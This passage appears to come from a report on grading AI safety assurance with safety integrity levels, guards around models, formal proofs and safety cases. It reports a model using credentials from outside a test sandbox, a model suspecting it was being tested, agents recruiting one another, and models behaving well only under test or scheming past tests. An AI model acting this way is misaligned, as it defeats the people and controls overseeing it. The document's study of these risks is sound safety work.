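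Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is impressive for an event the small sample may never have contained, but a factor of ten is the width of a whole SIL. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of any answer that would have helped the requester.

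In 2026 researchers extended these methods in several directions:

- Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then applied the importance-sampling correction. They could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. The method requires access to the model's weights.
- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, altered the weights themselves. They estimated more than 300 events, some as rare as 10⁻⁹, in models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In their easiest setting to verify, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling for events rarer than 10⁻⁷.
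- Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, looked for the school-level maths problems that a model was most likely to get wrong. This cut the number of runs by up to 156 times. Models with indistinguishable benchmark scores turned out to have substantially different failure rates.
- Eshra and colleagues needed only the model's answers. They estimated how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce excessively long ones, using as few as 200 queries.

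Eshra and colleagues estimate a small probability by multiplying larger ones. If a tenth of prompts produce a fairly long answer, a tenth of those produce a longer one, and a fifth of those produce an answer over the limit, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002. Testers can estimate each of these fractions from a modest sample. However, the prompts come from a mathematical construction, and Eshra and colleagues say that the results are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

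This work seriously weakens the argument from sample size, but its estimates are still not accurate enough for a SIL claim. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ in the smaller of their two models, Yang and colleagues report an error that averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude at the 95th percentile. If the estimate is 10⁻⁸, the true probability might therefore be anywhere from about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Importance sampling can also miss a type of failure. If testers find one type with a probability of 10⁻⁷ but miss another with a probability of 10⁻⁴, their estimate will be about a thousand times too low.

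The methods also leave most of the other obstacles in place. Each assumes a definition of failure, a set or distribution of inputs, and a fixed model. Yang and colleagues, for example, estimate the chance of an event for one prompt at a time, but Angell and colleagues found that rewording a prompt can change that chance by several orders of magnitude. The methods suit maths problems best, because each problem has a right answer and the tester can define the whole range of questions.

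Wu and Hilton suggest a way to test models that behave well only under test. Testers would define a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some probability to anything the model might meet in use. They would then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action over that distribution, without having to find an input that triggers one. No one has yet done this for a frontier model.

### Measured rates and the SIL bands

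Developers already publish rates of misbehaviour that could be mistaken for the failure rates in the SIL tables. In November 2026, Anthropic reported tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine a model's actions. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

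SILs are defined by failures per real demand or per hour of operation, whereas Anthropic counted failures per scenario, and its testers chose the scenarios. If its rates were read as probabilities of failure on demand anyway, 3.1% would be in the SIL 1 band and 39% would be too high for any SIL. The published rate does not show how often ordinary tasks would give Mythos 5.2 a similar opportunity to leave its sandbox. If one task in 10,000 did, it would leave on about 3 × 10⁻⁶ of tasks, and if one in ten did, on about 3 × 10⁻³.

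The rate at which a model breaks out of a sandbox is also more like the frequency with which a pressure vessel overpressures than like a protection's probability of failure on demand, because the model is the source of the danger. A SIL would apply to whatever stops the model from doing harm once it gets out.

The results are more useful for comparing models. The rate fell by a factor of almost 13 from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in the same kind of test, which is more than the step from one SIL to the next. However, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

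### Old obstacles and new ones

Conventional software has several of the same difficulties. Its engineers also struggle with specifications, and problems with specifications were the main cause of 44% of the incidents in HSE's study. They have to choose between a rate per demand and a rate per hour, and a program's reliability can vary greatly from one site to another. Identical copies fail together, as the navigation units on Ariane 5 did. Zhao concludes that the concepts of software reliability still apply to language models and that only the modelling becomes harder.

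That is right about the concepts, but it understates the advantages conventional engineers have. A shutdown system's specification may be wrong, but it exists, and reviewers can check the program against it. The system also has one job, so engineers can list most of the conditions it will meet. Even with these advantages, they could rarely demonstrate a failure rate for software, which is why the standards prescribed methods instead. A developer of frontier models who cannot demonstrate a failure rate has the same problem, but less other evidence to offer instead.

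People have always attacked ordinary software, but safety engineers could often leave attacks to security specialists and exclude them from the failure rate. This is much harder with a chatbot, because an attacker needs no special access and uses the same text box as everyone else.

Two of the problems have no close precedent in safety engineering. OpenAI's agents apparently recruited one another, which redundant controllers do not do, although they may share a fault. A trained model may also learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Ordinary software does this only if someone writes it to, as Volkswagen's engineers did to pass emissions tests on diesel cars. Investigators could find and read that code, but a trained model may contain no readable rule.

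## Grading assurance without a failure rate for the model, 2024 to 2026

When engineers cannot assign a credible failure rate to a model, they can still assign one to separate protective equipment around it. They can also try to prove limits on what the whole system will do, or demand a more thorough safety argument when more is at stake. All three approaches require more assurance for more dangerous uses, but only the first lets engineers use SILs unchanged.

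### A guard around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend compensating for a weakly assured component with a guard, a simpler component that checks the weaker one's behaviour during operation and intervenes if necessary. Braband and Schäbe had suggested much the same for AI in railways.

Suppose a model controls a robot arm in a workshop, using camera images and spoken instructions. The hazard analysis finds that the arm could seriously injure a worker if it moves faster than 250 millimetres a second. The engineers fit a limiter that has its own speed sensors on the joints and cuts the motor power and applies the brakes above that speed. The limiter works without any information about the task the model is carrying out.

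The risk assessment gives the limiter SIL 2, which in frequent use means fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. Suppose that it achieves 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, or about one failure in 230 years, and that staff test it once a year. King's formula for a single-channel function then gives the accident frequency for any model, good or bad:

| How often the model commands a dangerous speed | Accidents with the limiter fitted |
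|---|---|
| Once in ten years | One in 4,700 years |
| Once a year | One in 580 years |
| Once a day | One in 230 years |
| 100 times a day | One in 230 years |

If staff stop the robot and repair the limiter after the first accident, accidents cannot be more frequent than limiter failures, however badly the model behaves. The engineers can therefore assume the worst about the model and still meet the target. They can also install a new version of the model without restarting the count of failure-free hours.

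Suitable hardware already exists. A press release on the German science news service idw describes a SIL 2/SIL 3 robot controller from NexCOBOT that can run ordinary computing and safety tasks on the same board. Sharing a board saves parts, but engineers have to show that the ordinary tasks cannot disturb the safety tasks. This separation matters more when the ordinary task is a frontier model that can write and run code, because the calculation above would no longer hold if the model could change the limiter's settings.

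### What a guard has to measure

The limiter works because speed is easy to measure from outside the model. Bloomfield and Rushby call the region of operation in which a system remains safe its viability domain. Nuclear reactor operators can monitor whether the reactor stays in this region through a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without tracking every detail of the core.

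*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) observes that many safety limits depend only on the robot's physical relation to its surroundings, such as its distance from an obstacle. In the proposed design, a large module condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short summary. A separate module combines this summary with the distance readings and chooses the action. Current tools cannot verify the whole model, so the design is meant to make formal verification practical for the part that makes the safety-critical choice.

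Each hazard needs its own limit, since even a slow arm can crush someone against a wall. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey of robots that touch people and objects, finds that stating force limits in language is not enough and that a certified low-level controller is needed to keep forces within them.

A guard also loses much of its value if it relies on another trained model. *VLSA* (2025) adds a layer that alters a robot's movements to keep it clear of obstacles, but the layer relies on a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to identify them. If that model overlooks a glass bottle, the layer will not steer the robot around it. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) tested three such models as safety monitors in three robot case studies. The models could give useful warnings before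 unsafe events, but the paper leaves combining those warnings with conventional safety mechanisms to future work.

Finally, a guard needs a safe action to take. Cutting the power stops a robot arm but makes a drone fall. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor that instead prevents a drone's AI from sending unexpectedly large changes of direction to the propellers. They suggest that this may reduce how much engineers have to demonstrate about the AI itself. Another design switches to a conventional controller when the AI performs poorly. Poor performance is difficult to detect in an image classifier, because during operation there is usually no correct answer to compare its output with.

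### An industrial example

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, developed a guard architecture for the technology company Hitachi. According to the institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, the guarded AI controlled a simulated robot arm that had to move a block to a target without hitting a worker who entered its workspace. The AI had learned by trial and error, which did not guarantee that its movements would be safe.

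Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration*, worked through a list of general AI risk factors, judged how each could affect an AI-controlled robot that works with people, and chose measures to reduce the risk during operation. Together the measures form an "AI Safety Envelope" around the AI, based on the architectural measures described in TR 5469. The paper presents the method as a general one because little earlier work dealt with safety architectures for AI that controls machines.

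In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure increased the proportion that ended safely, and the complete envelope increased it more than any single measure. The envelope sometimes intervened when the AI would have completed the task safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS judged the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

These results support using several different measures, but Fraunhofer IKS does not give the envelope a SIL. Even if all 10,000 scenarios had ended safely, the 3/p rule would show only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 end badly, and only for that mix of simulated situations. The speed limiter has a stronger basis for its SIL because engineers can calculate its hardware failure rate from component data and develop its software by the prescribed methods.

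### When the harm is in the answer

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards for tasks where checking a result is simpler than producing it, but checking is not simple when the model is a chatbot and the danger is that it explains how to grow a pathogen. Whether a paragraph about fermentation helps an attacker depends on whether it is correct, what the attacker already knows and what the chatbot has said before. Only an expert or another capable model could judge that, and a model used as the guard would need a credible failure rate of its own.

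Filters that use AI may still prevent a great deal of harm, but engineers cannot assign them a SIL as they can for a speed limiter, and the filters may share weaknesses with the model they check. Bloomfield and Rushby are even more critical of developers who reduce risk mainly by adjusting the model itself, an approach they compare to a fox guarding the henhouse.

Conventional software can guard against some AI failures. If an AI agent pays invoices, an ordinary program can block any payment above £500. A phone company's billing assistant cannot reveal another customer's account if the database gives it only the logged-in customer's records. But the assistant might still falsely tell that customer that a dispute is over. A program could look up the dispute's real status, but it would first have to recognise that "you're all set" was a claim about the dispute.

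### Cheaper proofs for the guard's software

AI may also make it easier to build trustworthy guards. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One of the components was seL4, the small core of an operating system. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, that the effort of proving software correct has risen steeply with the size of the system, and that AI tools could change this.

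Cheaper proofs would strengthen Thomas's objection to reserving the strongest methods for the highest SILs, because the makers of a SIL 2 speed limiter could then use proofs too.

However, a proof covers only the stated properties, such as a program never crashing with a memory error. Proving this for the limiter would rule out one cause of failure, but it would not show that the speed sensors work or that 250 millimetres a second is slow enough. It would also not provide evidence about the model that the limiter restrains.

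### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proof in *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024). They want to obtain quantitative guarantees about an AI system's behaviour from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system and its surroundings behave. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model.

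One kind of proof uses a function V that gives a score to every possible state of the system and its surroundings. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 in every harmful state, and on average it never rises from one step to the next. It follows that:

chance of ever reaching a harmful state ≤ V(starting state)

The reasoning is the same as for a gambler who cannot go into debt and whose money does not grow on average. If the gambler starts with £0.0001, the chance of ever reaching £1 is at most one in 10,000, because otherwise the money would grow on average. Similarly, a starting score of 10⁻⁴ would limit a robot's chance of causing harm to one in 10,000. It would take about 30,000 failure-free tests to support that figure with 95% confidence.

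Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking one is much easier. People can therefore let an AI system search for one without trusting it, as long as they can trust the small program that checks the result.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. Suppose the engineers have a 1% doubt that the world model covers every dangerous situation, because a worker might, for example, climb over a barrier. By the worst-case formula of Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, the chance of harm could then be:

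0.01 + 10⁻⁴ − (0.01 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.0101

Nearly all of this comes from the doubt about the world model, so a tighter proof would hardly help.

Bloomfield and Rushby make a related objection, that guaranteed safe AI covers only three of their eight stages of critical-system engineering: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the system. The approach may assume the other five implicitly, but Bloomfield and Rushby want explicit attention to hazard analysis, to checking that the requirements deal with every hazard, and to the overall assurance case. They consider these the most important, difficult and failure-prone parts of the work.

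### What became of the programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. Ammann, who now directs the programme, says it originally aimed to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

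The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without special funding, and that ARIA would probably not have found a suitable team to develop them. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

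By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme, due to end in late 2027, now aims mainly to verify what AI produces, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. The plans also include physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. Engineers would certify the combined behaviour of all three. This resembles a guard architecture, and the guarantee again covers the system rather than the model.

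Ammann's plan also partly addresses the objection about the missing stages. She acknowledges that as proofs become easier, trust depends increasingly on specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and research on how affected groups could agree on acceptable risks. The tools might make requirements easier to check, but people would still have to recognise hazards left out of the world model.

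### Matching the argument to the stakes

Developers can still vary the depth of the assurance case when neither a guard nor a proof is possible. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other industries followed after their own disasters. Regulators set goals and left companies to show how they met them. Habli and colleagues observe that assessors expect more detailed arguments and evidence when a system is more critical, novel or uncertain.

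The BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") connects four levels of reasoning. The top level concerns whether the benefits and risks of using the system are fairly distributed. The next level is an argument about the safety of the whole system in its setting, supported by arguments about any specialised or general-purpose models inside it. Evidence about a frontier model's dangerous abilities is therefore one part of a larger case about a particular use.

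Working from a particular use can produce clear requirements. One example is a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. The system must identify 95% of the active fires it observes, locate them to within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. It must not raise more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The developers could derive these figures because they knew what would happen if the system missed a fire or sent firefighters to the wrong place.

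Bloomfield and Rushby argue that moving from everyday reliability to the reliability of a critical system requires different methods of development and justification, so proportionate rigour does not mean doing more of the same work. They would also consider how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether people could reverse it. By that test, releasing a model's weights publicly needs a stronger case than offering the model through a service the developer can switch off.

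Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work. Industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod showed how a safety case can become a paper exercise.

### Putting a number on confidence

Engineers can tell from a SIL when they have done enough. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a numerical level of confidence could serve the same purpose for a frontier model. They applied Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for assurance cases, to a published template for arguing that a model cannot help cyberattackers enough to pose an unacceptable risk.

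In Assurance 2.0, developers first build an argument in which each claim follows logically from the claims or evidence beneath it. Reviewers then look for doubts, and the developers must resolve each one or explicitly accept the remaining risk. Assessors wait until this is done to estimate the probability that each basic element is true, and then combine the estimates.

Barrett and colleagues worked through a small part of the case, the claim that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim depended on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five more and switching the model off within another one. The argument had seven elements, made up of these three steps and four supporting assumptions, such as no delays between steps.

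They combined the probabilities in two ways. The product method multiplies them, which assumes that they are independent. The more cautious "sum of doubts" method adds up the chances that each element is wrong. To reach 95% confidence in the claim, each element needs a probability p of:

- product method: p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.27%
- sum of doubts: 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 99.29%

Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could be so sure, for example, that executives would switch off a profitable model. When they tried lower illustrative values, between 60% and 90% for the evidence behind the three steps, the product method gave only 20% confidence in the claim and summing the doubts gave none. A full safety case has many more elements. With 70, the product method would require 99.93% confidence in each.

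The arithmetic also penalises thoroughness, because every additional uncertain element lowers the total. Different lines of evidence for the same claim can increase confidence in it, but neither method accounts for this without manual adjustment. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using the results to compare arguments or decide where to do more work, and Barrett and colleagues agree.

### A panel of language models

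Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the probability estimates more reproducible. They used the Delphi method, in which experts make separate forecasts, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the experts, each prompted to play a role such as economist or policy analyst. The forecasting ran for up to five rounds and stopped early if the answers became similar enough.

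On 100 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, meaning that events given a 70% chance, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time. The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight concerns about the cybersecurity case was justified. It gave 67% to the concern that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down, and 19% to the concern that a model might scheme to get past the tests. The other six estimates ranged from 62% to 73%.

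Each estimate typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points over ten runs. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but 50 copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Success on general forecasting questions is also limited evidence of skill at judging a safety case. Barrett and colleagues expect that human experts will be needed for now, and that developers could resolve many of these doubts with more work.

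In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 people who work with safety cases had a negative view of numerical confidence methods, and only one had a positive view.

### The missing pass mark

Adler and Klaes warned that two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same assurance case because they have no agreed criteria for accepting one. Barrett and colleagues confirm that this is still a problem for frontier AI. A carmaker can look up how much rigour ISO 26262 requires, but no equivalent standard specifies how much is enough for a frontier model. Assurance 2.0 requires developers to resolve every doubt or accept the remaining risk, but it leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable.

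A pass mark for an assurance case would have to set both how safe a system must be and how confident people must be in that judgement. Ninety-five per cent confidence that a model poses no unacceptable risk still leaves a one in 20 chance that it does. That chance might be tolerable for a billing assistant but not for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

The objection is weaker for specific uses. The wildfire system has numerical requirements, and the robot's speed limiter has a SIL. In each case someone defined the harm and decided how much of it was tolerable, so assessors can check the evidence against the same target, though they may still disagree about the quality of the evidence.

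Assessors of a general-purpose model could agree on a review procedure before they agree on a failure rate. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the development team look for flaws first, followed by colleagues who did not work on the case, and then outsiders. They cite a missile defence system in which an external review found a risk of accidental launch. A regulator could require more of these reviews as the stakes rise, much as IEC 61508 requires assessors with greater independence at higher SILs and the AI Assurance Levels require deeper audits. Reviewers would then do comparable work, though they might still disagree on whether to approve a model.

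Only a decision about acceptable harm can settle such a disagreement, and engineers cannot make that decision alone. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in AI regulation. The first heading in the list is "Define the harms and acceptable risks".
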